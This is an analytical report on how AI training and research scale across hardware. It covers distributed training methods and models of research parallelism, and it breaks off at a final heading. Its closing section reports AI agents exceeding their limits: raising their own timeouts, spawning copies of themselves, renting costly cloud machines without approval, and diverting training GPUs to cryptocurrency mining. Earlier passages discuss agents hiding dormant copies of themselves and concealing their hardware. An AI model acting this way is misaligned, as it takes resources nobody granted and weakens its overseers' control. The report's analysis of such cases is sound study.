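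Epoch AI's plan is a calculation, but AI companies already use its basic method of training across several sites. *multicluster training*, a collection of company statements, reports that Google did so for its Gemini model and that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Microsoft says the network between its AI data centres can carry 400 trillion bits per second, a fifteenth of what the plan requires.

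### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the need for such large links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 updates without contacting the others, then subtracts its new weights from its starting weights and sends the difference. The sites average these differences and treat the result as one large gradient. They apply it with momentum, so each change carries over part of the previous ones. This gives a better model than averaging the weights alone.

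If the sites exchange data only once every 500 updates, the 235,000 exchanges in the DeepSeek example become 470. The home connection would then need about 11 years instead of more than 5,000. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 would cut this to about 16 months. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, also sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues, which lowers the peak load on the links.

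Copies that train alone for longer drift further apart, which can make the averaged model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) includes a small two-worker test that measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Ordinary training reached 34.1, while DiLoCo reached 35.4 with 128 updates between exchanges and 36.4 with 512. Going from 128 to 512 cut the data sent from 94 gigabytes to 24. With four workers, exchanging every 128 updates gave a slightly better result than ordinary training, so differences this small may be partly chance.

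Adding workers also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from a 2025 paper by Charles and colleagues that going from one worker to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern continued, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as a central cluster to produce an equally good model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of how governments might regulate such training, cites more favourable results from the same researchers. In some settings DiLoCo beat ordinary data parallelism, and it became more effective as models grew. Both findings can be true if larger models lose less efficiency at any given number of workers, but nobody has tested this by training a frontier model on thousands of scattered workers.

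Waiting for every site is also a problem because one hardware failure can delay them all. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the chips into groups that never wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more influence to those that have processed more text, and sends back the combined model weights. A group that fails rejoins later.

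In their simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight such groups used 88 per cent of the cluster's capacity for useful work. A conventional system used 58 per cent if it could drop failed chips and continue, and 27 per cent if it couldn't. When the researchers added temporary machines to double the number of chips for half of the work, the method cut training time by 25 per cent, which is what perfect division would give. The conventional system saved no time, because it had to move the model to the new machines and exchange data over slower links.

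*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, says the company used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried only 2 to 5 billion bits per second, and training ran over 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional methods. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, accuracy averaged 64.1 per cent with the new method and 64.4 per cent with ordinary training. These are Google's own results, and its published comparisons for models that use all their weights on every token stop at 9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have.

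### Training over the internet

Some small companies want to train models on computers that belong to many different owners. By the end of 2025, the largest completed runs included INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, and Consilience, with 40 billion. Epoch AI estimates that such runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models of the time. The Templar network was training a model with 72 billion weights at about 1/300 the speed of a frontier data centre.

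The slow connections seem to have hindered INTELLECT-1 fairly little. Its computers trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes, or 16 per cent of the total time, exchanging updates. The finished model scored about as well as a conventionally trained one that used a similar amount of computing. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a system for training models with more than 100 billion weights over such connections, and Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to prevent much larger training runs.

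The harder problem is getting enough computers. The compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued through 2026, the gap would shrink from about 1,000-fold to 250-fold. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, used people's home computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, it could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised networks to catch up with the frontier this decade.

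An agent could be in a different position from these companies, which have to attract volunteers or pay them. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest single site held less than 2 per cent of them. An agent that could rent spare time on many of the other chips might assemble more computing power than any one site offers, though it would lose some efficiency and have to manage thousands of unreliable machines.

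### Finding an answer once and copying it

Arbital's case for central clusters is partly that the agent can send their results wherever it needs them. The machines training a model must exchange data hundreds of thousands of times, but the finished model can be delivered in one transfer. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. The home connection that would need over 5,000 years to take part in training it in the ordinary way could transmit the finished model in about a day. Other results are smaller still. A cluster might spend months finding a better solar panel design that fits into a few megabytes.

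Copying also avoids repeated work. If a solution takes 1,000 GPU-hours to find and 100 factories can use it, finding it once saves 99,000 GPU-hours. This is a reason to solve each problem only once, but not necessarily in a cluster, because a small machine in one of the factories could send out its results just as easily. The case for a large cluster depends on whether the work needs frequent exchanges between processors, or whether computing is cheaper at a large site.

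The input may also be much larger than the answer. A factory robot that reacts to live video would need to send the video to the cluster but would receive only a few instructions in return. An agent could save that bandwidth by running a copy of the trained model at the factory.

How much fabric an agent needs depends on which kind of work it does most.

| Work | What the machines exchange | Where fast links are needed |
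|---|---|---|
| Training a model | A gradient for every weight, or a combined change every few hundred updates | Across the whole cluster, or within each site |
| Serving users | Partial results from each layer | Among the GPUs that run one copy |
| Independent search | A problem at the start and a result at the end | Within each copy only |

In the earlier example of a 100-gigabyte model, a single chain of thought ran fastest on about twelve GPUs. A cluster of a million such GPUs serving users this way would amount to more than 80,000 separate machines on one site. They might share cheap power and staff, but they would hardly need to exchange any data.

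Independent search needs even less coordination. Gwern notes in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* that the chess program Stockfish and the Go program Leela Zero have relied on volunteers' computers across the internet. He guesses that a company that built one giant cluster but turned out to need mostly search might have overpaid by about 20 per cent. Searches that share their discoveries along the way need more communication.

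Training now includes a lot of this kind of work. In reinforcement learning, a language model makes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the training system changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The machines making the attempts need only an occasional copy of the weights, which can be a few updates out of date. Over 800 computers across the internet contributed to training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Making the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights. As companies put more of their training budgets into reinforcement learning, a smaller share of the work requires a single large, tightly connected cluster.

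### Reasons to spread out

Limited electricity is the most immediate reason to build in several places. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that supplying five gigawatts to one site in the United States is difficult. Of the gas power plants Epoch AI examined, none had more than about 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Grid operators take over 55 months to process requests to connect more than 200 megawatts, and even the country's strongest transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. By contrast, Epoch AI cites an estimate that new data centres could use 76 gigawatts of spare capacity across the grid if they reduced their power use for 22 hours a year.

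Cooling adds to each site's power demand. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre's peak power is 1.2 to 1.4 times what its computing hardware uses, depending mostly on the operator. New Carlisle would therefore need around 200 megawatts on top of its 1,037, enough to run a fair-sized data centre.

Despite these limits, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Using several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and adds network links that can fail. A central cluster is also safer because it can run any training method designed for scattered sites, while the reverse isn't true. A long-lived agent that didn't know which methods it would use later would have the same reason to concentrate its hardware.

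Distance also delays the answers. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Someone who waits a minute for a report won't notice the 100 milliseconds it takes to reach a cluster 10,000 kilometres away and get a reply, but an agent that calls a program there 10,000 times in sequence would lose about 17 minutes. If a machine has to correct its movements 100 times a second, the computer controlling it can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, even if it computes instantly.

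Self-protection gives an agent another reason to spread out. Damage is usually confined to one place, so Omohundro expects an agent to disperse its data and its copies. If an agent runs at three sites, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. Distance does not protect against a software fault in every copy, or against an owner who decides to shut them all down.

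Omohundro's argument does not require an agent to give up its cluster, however. Storing 671 gigabytes takes a few disks, so an agent could do its main work in one place and keep dormant copies of itself elsewhere. It would need processors at the other sites only if it had to resume work there quickly. Scattered computing would be more useful to an agent whose plans depended on concealment, since governments can track large data centres much more easily than thousands of small machines.

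### If training became serial

All the reasons for building large GPU clusters assume that training can still be split across many processors in the future. Gwern suggests that this may not hold, because many important problems in scientific computing are highly serial and deep learning is unusually easy to split. A new training method might learn much more from each example but need millions or billions of small updates in sequence. Researchers might also return to recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time even during training.

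In that case, a few dozen or a hundred GPUs might do all the useful work of a training run. Adding more would slow the run down, because messages would have farther to travel. The rest of a million-GPU cluster could serve older models but would otherwise sit idle. Suppose a specialised chip could complete each update in 1 millisecond, while a GPU took 50. A company with the specialised chips could finish in six months a training run that would take competitors using GPUs 25 years.

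Gwern puts the probability of this scenario below 25 per cent. He still thinks a company spending over $100 billion on GPUs should spend at least $100 million, or 0.1 per cent of $100 billion, on protection against it, perhaps by buying the right to order wafer-scale chips from Cerebras later. Even if the probability were only 1 per cent, the protection would be worth its price if it prevented a loss of more than $10 billion.

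Recent evidence mostly favours parallel training over serial training. Useful batch sizes seem to grow as models train on more text, and reinforcement learning attempts can run side by side. OpenAI has since bought Cerebras hardware on a much larger scale than Gwern proposed, but it uses the chips to generate answers quickly for customers. Gwern's scenario also depends on a method that nobody has found yet, so his probability is a personal judgement. If someone did find it, an agent that wanted to train a better successor would want the fastest small machine it could get rather than a giant cluster.

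## Models of research: faster researchers or more of them

An agent that sets out to train a better successor or design a better chip is doing research. If ten thousand slow copies of the agent would make discoveries as quickly as a hundred copies running a hundred times as fast, it can buy whichever machines are cheaper. If the fast copies would make discoveries sooner, it has a reason to pay extra for speed.

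### Time that extra staff can't replace

Yudkowsky argues that discoveries form chains. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. He therefore treats time as an economic resource and defines it as "serial causal depth", the ability for events to happen one after another.

Computers can perform a great many steps in sequence. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain about 10^12 remarks. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor in 2013 could complete about 100 times as many sequential steps in a day, though each step is far simpler than a remark.

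Yudkowsky's main example from industry is Intel, which spent about 17 per cent of its sales on research. Intel could have doubled its research staff, though with difficulty, to try to develop new generations of chips in half the time, but it didn't. He infers that Intel expected its largest gains to come from discoveries that had to follow its current ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

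Another possible explanation is that Intel was saving money. Suppose there are ten ways to attack a problem, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. A company that tries all ten at once pays for ten trials. If it tries five first and the other five only if those fail, it has the same 89 per cent chance of success but pays for 6.6 trials on average, though it may have to wait twice as long. Intel's choice suggests that more researchers wouldn't have been worth their cost, but they might still have sped up its work.

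Yudkowsky also thinks that science as a whole gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The world had far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than in the previous forty years, but in his view it didn't change more during the later period. He admits that he is relying on his impression of many fields he knows only from a distance.

In a smaller example, Garry Kasparov played a chess game in 1999 against a "World Team" on the internet. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, so numbers helped, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. He read the team's public discussions during the game, which Yudkowsky says substantially weakens the evidence.

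Even if science scales poorly with headcount, the consequences for an AI depend on why. If discoveries have to build on one another, copies of an AI will face the same limit as human scientists. But Yudkowsky thinks the most plausible reasons are specific to humans. Established scientists may defend old theories until they retire, and a field may have room for only a few people in important roles. Each new scientist also needs years of schooling, while an AI can copy what it knows. If he is right, copies of an AI would scale better than people, which would strengthen the case for parallel hardware.

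By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected hardware speed to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, partly because processors had gained little serial speed since 2004. Together, his judgements imply a ranking with minds that think in better ways first, faster minds second and a larger number of minds last.

### Hanson's questions

The economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas with Yudkowsky and expected growth to come from the whole economy instead of one AI. In a 1998 model, he considered computers that could run emulations of human brains. Anyone with enough computers could turn them into skilled workers, and the world economy would double every few months. Yudkowsky objects that the model leaves out minds smarter than humans, so it can't show what happens when such minds design even smarter ones.

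Yudkowsky also describes how Hanson tests claims about AI. Hanson asks why humans lack each ability that an AI is supposed to have, and why an AI would escape each obstacle that humans face. For example, most people can't work on science because someone has to grow food and drive lorries. An AI that had to support itself might also have little computing power left for research.

Yudkowsky answers that a person needs a whole brain even for routine work, while an AI could do such work with a small program and use most of its hardware for research. Hanson's method then raises the question of why other AIs wouldn't compete for the same jobs and drive down the pay. Yudkowsky replies that this competition wouldn't matter much if one AI were well ahead of the others.

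The disagreement affects what hardware an agent would want. An AI far ahead of its rivals could choose machines for its research alone. An AI that was one among many would also need machines that did paid work cheaply, which for most customers means slower processors that many users share.

### Waiting for the instruments

Researchers who think faster may still have to wait for their instruments. Suppose a project needs 100 days of thought and 100 days of measurement, one after the other. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast finishes in 102 days instead of 200, which is less than twice as fast. A mathematician with the same increase in thinking speed would finish a project consisting of 200 days of thought in four days.

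Yudkowsky contrasts mathematicians, who are limited almost entirely by how fast they think, with particle physicists, who depend on accelerators that are expensive and slow to build. There is no obvious way for faster thinking alone to speed up particle physics. Similarly, he suggests that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be held back by limited telescope time.

He believes most research is closer to mathematics in this respect, because most laboratories close at night. If their equipment were the main constraint, they would run it around the clock, as observatories and accelerators do. This is reasonable evidence, but a laboratory can close while its cell cultures continue to grow, and some owners may not want to pay a night shift.

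Instruments could also improve. There has been little reason to build them for faster thinkers, because nobody can buy faster brains for researchers today. Omohundro's resource balance principle implies that once thinking became fast, a rational agent would move its money to whatever still limited its progress. But building a new instrument takes much longer than rewriting a program, so the agent might still spend a long time waiting.

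Yudkowsky replies that a fast thinker could use the wait to get more out of existing data. He imagines a civilisation of fast thinkers locked in a box with a slow internet connection, looking for the quickest way to get better tools. In his example, they predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone, order custom proteins from a laboratory, and use them to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins well, but the molecular factories he had in mind haven't followed. This suggests that the later steps need more than prediction, though it doesn't refute him, because predicting the shape of a natural protein is only one part of designing a factory.

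The main instrument in AI research is a cluster of GPUs. The researchers would run on GPUs too, so an agent would have to divide its chips between thinking about experiments and running them.

### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate how much progress faster researchers would make by first imagining slower ones. They compare three companies with the same total computing power but different staff.

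| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

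AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person, so they would do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The company would have 10 million H100s, but for each year of work the researchers did, the cluster would run for only a fiftieth of a calendar year. This would be equivalent to having 200,000 H100s, or one per researcher, compared with 2,500 per researcher at NormalCorp.

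Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year, even though both use the same amount of computing. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If losing that much time and staff slows research so much, gaining more of both should speed it up a great deal. They estimate that AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who thinks it would gain little has to explain why more speed would stop helping at exactly the speed of today's researchers.

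One possible explanation is that labour and computing have to be in balance. A wheat farmer loses most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gains little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing available for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without obviously passing a point of balance. That growth was gradual, though, and researchers adapted their methods along the way. If SlowCorp had always existed in a world with little time and many chips, it would have developed training runs that finish in a day and software that tunes its own settings. It might then do much better than a SlowCorp created today, which would narrow the gap that supports the argument.

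The symmetry may also fail because experiments contain serial steps. SlowCorp seems hopeless partly because none of its training runs can last longer than a week, and even 500 million GPUs can't compress every run into that time. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore both this difficulty and AutomatedCorp's apparent ability to run experiments for years, but these considerations may still affect readers' intuitions about how badly SlowCorp would do.

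We can partly correct for this by changing the schedule. Suppose SlowCorp's staff work four hours a year for 50 years, while 200,000 GPUs run the whole time. The staff would still do only about a week's work in total, but they could start each session with results from a year of experiments. This company would probably achieve much more than the original SlowCorp, so part of the gap comes from slow experiments rather than slow researchers.

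A real AutomatedCorp would have only one calendar year for its experiments. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the one before, the company can complete only twelve in a row, however fast its researchers think. Each month would feel like more than four years to the researchers. More chips would let the company run more experiments at once, but it would need faster chips or shorter experiments to complete more than twelve in a row.

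Greenblatt and Lifland do expect experiments to need less compute. They suggest that by then a week on 100 H100s might be enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-4. However, small experiments may miss some of the most valuable ideas, a problem James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Some breakthroughs, including the transformer and mixtures of experts, help only at large scale, so a researcher with one GPU might try such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

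### The parallel penalty

Economists usually describe the parallel penalty in research with a power law. If *n* researchers work at the same time, the rate at which they make progress is proportional to

*n*^λ,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0, extra researchers add nothing.

| Increase in researchers | Increase in progress at λ = 0.4 | Increase in progress at λ = 0.75 |
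|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |
| 50 times | 4.8 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 16 times | 178 times |
| 1 million times | 251 times | 31,623 times |

Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a severe penalty for adding researchers. Their comparison roughly matches λ = 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and λ = 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With those values, AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increase in staff and NormalCorp's fivefold advantage over SlowCorp each multiply output by slightly more than three. Most of the gain they predict must therefore come from speed and quality.

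Making the same researchers 50 times as fast avoids this penalty. They would have the same number of colleagues to coordinate with, and each could build on the others' results 50 times as often. If nothing else held them back, they would progress 50 times as fast, compared with 4.8 or 19 times for a team 50 times as large.

Waiting for experiments quickly reduces this advantage, however. By Amdahl's law, if researchers spend 19 per cent of a project waiting for something that doesn't speed up, thinking 50 times as fast makes the project only 4.8 times as fast. Having 50 times as many researchers would give the same speedup at λ = 0.4. At λ = 0.75, the two are equal when waiting takes up only 3 per cent of the project. A larger team has to wait for experiments too, but a λ estimated from real teams would already include that delay.

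The value of λ is hard to learn from history because ideas also get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation that includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = α*S*^λ*A*^(−β).

Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant for research productivity. A larger β means progress gets harder more quickly as technology advances. The paper assumes that the number of researchers has grown by 4 per cent a year while technology has improved by 1.25 per cent a year. For technology to keep growing at a constant rate, the growth in researchers has to offset the increasing difficulty of progress, so 4λ = 1.25β, and β is 3.2 times λ.

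This condition fixes only the ratio of the two numbers. The same history fits λ = 0.4 with β = 1.28, and λ = 0.75 with β = 2.4. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose 50-fold, research would initially speed up by a factor of 4.8 under the first pair and 19 under the second. An agent choosing between fast processors and many processors would need to know λ itself.

The penalty may also worsen as teams grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a rapidly growing population of AI researchers might do the most easily divided work first, leaving later ones with work that is harder to divide. In that case, a λ measured on teams of a hundred people would be too optimistic for a million copies.

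Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often involve a very large number of AI copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, people will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), this workforce could then grow 100-fold if efficiency keeps improving at its current pace. That would make progress about 32 times as fast at λ = 0.75, but only 6.3 times as fast at λ = 0.4.

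Making AI researchers better may not substitute indefinitely for adding more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of improvement. Gains in efficiency let the same chips supply more automated research labour, much as population growth supplies more workers. Gains in capability raise the limit on what that labour can achieve without increasing the amount of it. In the model, a fixed population of AI researchers can't sustain exponential growth, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Growth also slows if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, since the AI researchers then have to wait for people.

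### A ceiling on useful work

A power law puts no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research. Even at λ = 0.4, it implies that enough researchers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, which Trammell (2026) argues is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over, and no number of them can do all this in ten minutes with today's tools.

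Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds to the standard model a ceiling on how much research can usefully be done in parallel. "Parallelization technology" is his term for what raises that ceiling, meaning the methods and tools for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example would be a simulator accurate enough to test many factory designs at once, and another is software for running teams of AI agents. The amount of useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to use them in parallel.

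Suppose a laboratory's methods allow 1,000 researchers to do useful work at once. If it runs 10,000 copies of an AI, 9,000 of them repeat work or wait, and doubling the number of copies achieves nothing. Improving its methods by 20 per cent would put 200 more copies to use. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than this limit has, but that this could change if automation makes researchers plentiful.

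His model has three possible outcomes once AI has taken over research. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, it never limits progress, and the standard model's predictions hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

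Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. Training runs and other experiments contain serial steps that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten. AI researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of the same model tend to share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

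New copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge and immediately share their code and notes, so Trammell expects the ceiling to jump when machines replace people. AI researchers could also become better at choosing which experiments to run, or more varied in how they think. He concludes that automation would greatly speed up innovation, but that predicting whether or when an explosion would occur requires knowing how quickly the ceiling rises.

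An agent at the ceiling, where more copies would be useless, should spend its next dollar on faster chips or better coordination. An agent below the ceiling may still get more from extra copies. Nobody knows where the ceiling is, so an agent would have to measure it before using the model to choose hardware.

### What researchers have measured

Trammell says that the question has "barely been studied" and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. The results would show at what size a group starts mostly repeating work, and how much that size changes with better coordination software. Because every group would have the same starting point and time limit, the experiment could separate the parallel penalty from the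 growing difficulty of finding ideas.

His longer paper on the model also proposes studying the improvements already made to NanoGPT. If each of two improvements works as well alone as with the other, different teams could have found them at the same time. If one is useful only once the other is in place, they probably had to come in order. The history could therefore show, without new experiments, how deep the chain of discoveries was.

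It is unclear whether anyone has run Trammell's experiment. Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents in a team, but they stopped at nine and didn't test AI research. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, compares existing experiments with the assumptions behind models of an intelligence explosion. He finds that extra agents help more with solving many problems quickly than with solving harder ones, and that the gains on hard problems are far smaller than those assumed in the models. But he extrapolates from small experiments to a billion agents, and he acknowledges he has less experimental data than he would like.

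AI companies provide rougher evidence. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an evaluation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Between October 2025 and October 2026, progress in capabilities doubled on Anthropic's internal measure, while some staff informally said that AI tools had made them 12 times as productive. O'Shei argues that researchers who program faster must still wait for experiments, because testing an idea requires time on a cluster.

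Suppose both figures were right and the tools caused the whole increase. The gap would fit Amdahl's law if about 45 per cent of the original work hadn't sped up at all. If the tools instead acted like 12 times as many researchers, it would also fit a parallel penalty with λ = 0.28. Faster experiments would help more under the first explanation and better coordination under the second, but we can't tell from these two figures which is right. The figures are also weak evidence, because staff may overestimate their own productivity and other changes at the company could have contributed to the doubling. Anthropic's own records might help settle the question, but METR said that most of the evidence it found most informative was redacted from the public report.

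## Records of AI agents: have any sought more computing?

An AI agent doing research would have a reason to want more chips if slow experiments held it up, and decision theory predicts that agents with many other goals would want them too. Only records of what AI systems have done can show whether any has acted on such a reason. A system that speeds up a chip because engineers asked it to demonstrates ability, but this doesn't show that it would seek more computing on its own. An agent that extends the time limit on its own task is closer to seeking computing, though it may only be trying to finish. An agent that uses processors nobody gave it would be better evidence, if it wanted them for their computing power.

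### Speeding up computers on request

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. An engineer writes instructions and supplies a first version of the program and an evaluator, another program that scores each new version. Language models propose changes to versions stored in a database. The evaluator runs and ranks the results, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best correct ones, with some variety among them, as starting points for further changes.

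According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, equivalent to 7,000 chips in a fleet of a million. It also sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by an average of 23 per cent, and removed redundant logic from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip. By Amdahl's law, if the calculation had taken up a tenth of the training time, speeding it up would shorten the whole run by only about 2 per cent. The 0.7 and 23 per cent figures are Google's, and outsiders can't easily check them because they concern private data centres.

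Google's engineers chose AlphaEvolve's targets and scoring, though this work may look like an AI improving its own hardware and training because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models. If the evaluator had given slower programs higher scores, AlphaEvolve would have searched for those instead.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

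Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the original code can be improved, and that real training runs wouldn't speed up by the same factor. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started from the same code. Mythos Preview's version ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own products.

Neither system needed an extra processor to achieve these gains. The results support Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would begin by improving code, because rewriting a wasteful program can save far more time than paying for a service that runs 2.5 times as fast. However, they show only that AI systems can get more out of existing hardware when someone tells them to.

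### More time and larger machines

The best-known early case of an agent trying to extend a limit involves the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in 2024. The system proposes small machine learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Sakana reported that when some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to change the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote a program that kept starting new copies of itself.

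The longer limit would have given the AI Scientist more time on the machine it already had. Programmers often respond to a timeout error by raising the limit, so a model that had learned from their code might do the same without any wider plan. The multiplying copies look more like an attempt to gain parallel capacity, but they all ran on one machine and added no processors. A programming mistake seems the most likely explanation for the copies.

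A more recent agent did obtain extra machines. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that in May 2026 an operator asked an agent to scan a hobbyist network. The agent used the operator's Amazon cloud account to rent five machines with 48 virtual processors each, and the bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. Cross says a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

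These 240 virtual processors are the clearest example here of an agent buying parallel capacity. The agent bought them for the task, and they would not have made its own language model run any faster. They probably did not help much with the task either, because a network-scanning program spends much of its time waiting for distant computers to reply. The bill averaged $54 per machine per hour, far more than such servers normally cost, so much of it was probably for something else, such as network traffic.

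The agent had no spending limit and didn't need anyone's approval, so it had little reason to compare five large machines with one small one. An agent following Omohundro's resource balance principle would have made that comparison. This looks more like poor judgement about someone else's money than a drive to acquire computing. Cross's account is also second-hand, so the details may be unreliable.

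### Processors diverted during training

A team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used reinforcement learning to train a programming agent called ROME. The agent practised in sandboxes, which are restricted environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing huge numbers of calculations.

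The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals in several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. The prompts contained no request to mine cryptocurrency, and the tasks didn't require it. The team concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and described such behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of learning to use tools.

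This is the only case here in which an agent reportedly took over GPUs, but mining uses computing to make money. An agent that wanted to think faster or for longer would have used those GPUs to run its own model. It could have spent the proceeds on better hardware, but the team's description mentions no purchase. The description also leaves out how many GPUs the agent used, how long it used them, how much it earned, and anything the model wrote before it acted.

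Several explanations remain possible because the model's reasoning isn't available. It seems unlikely that task reward directly caused the mining, which didn't help with the tasks, but training may have made the agent more likely to try whatever its tools allowed. Imitation is more plausible, since the internet has many instructions for mining cryptocurrency on spare GPUs and a model could have learned to do it from them.

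The mining may also have been an accident. The team drew its training material from more than 20,000 software repositories. If one of them contained a hidden mining program, the agent could have started it while installing or running software for a task. The same task might then have caused trouble in several runs, and the logs would still show the agent taking the first step. A more detailed log could rule this out. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* repeats the team's account but adds no independent check.

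Network traffic alone can't show whether an AI agent sought computing on its own initiative. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a criminal attack tool that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy server. Its operators look for other people's unprotected AI models and use them to direct attacks, so the owners pay for the computing. The operators instruct the agent in writing to break into more systems and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps, without asking a person for approval. The agent's mining traffic could look much like the traffic from ROME's servers, even though people gave it the goal.

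### The OpenAI agents' message board

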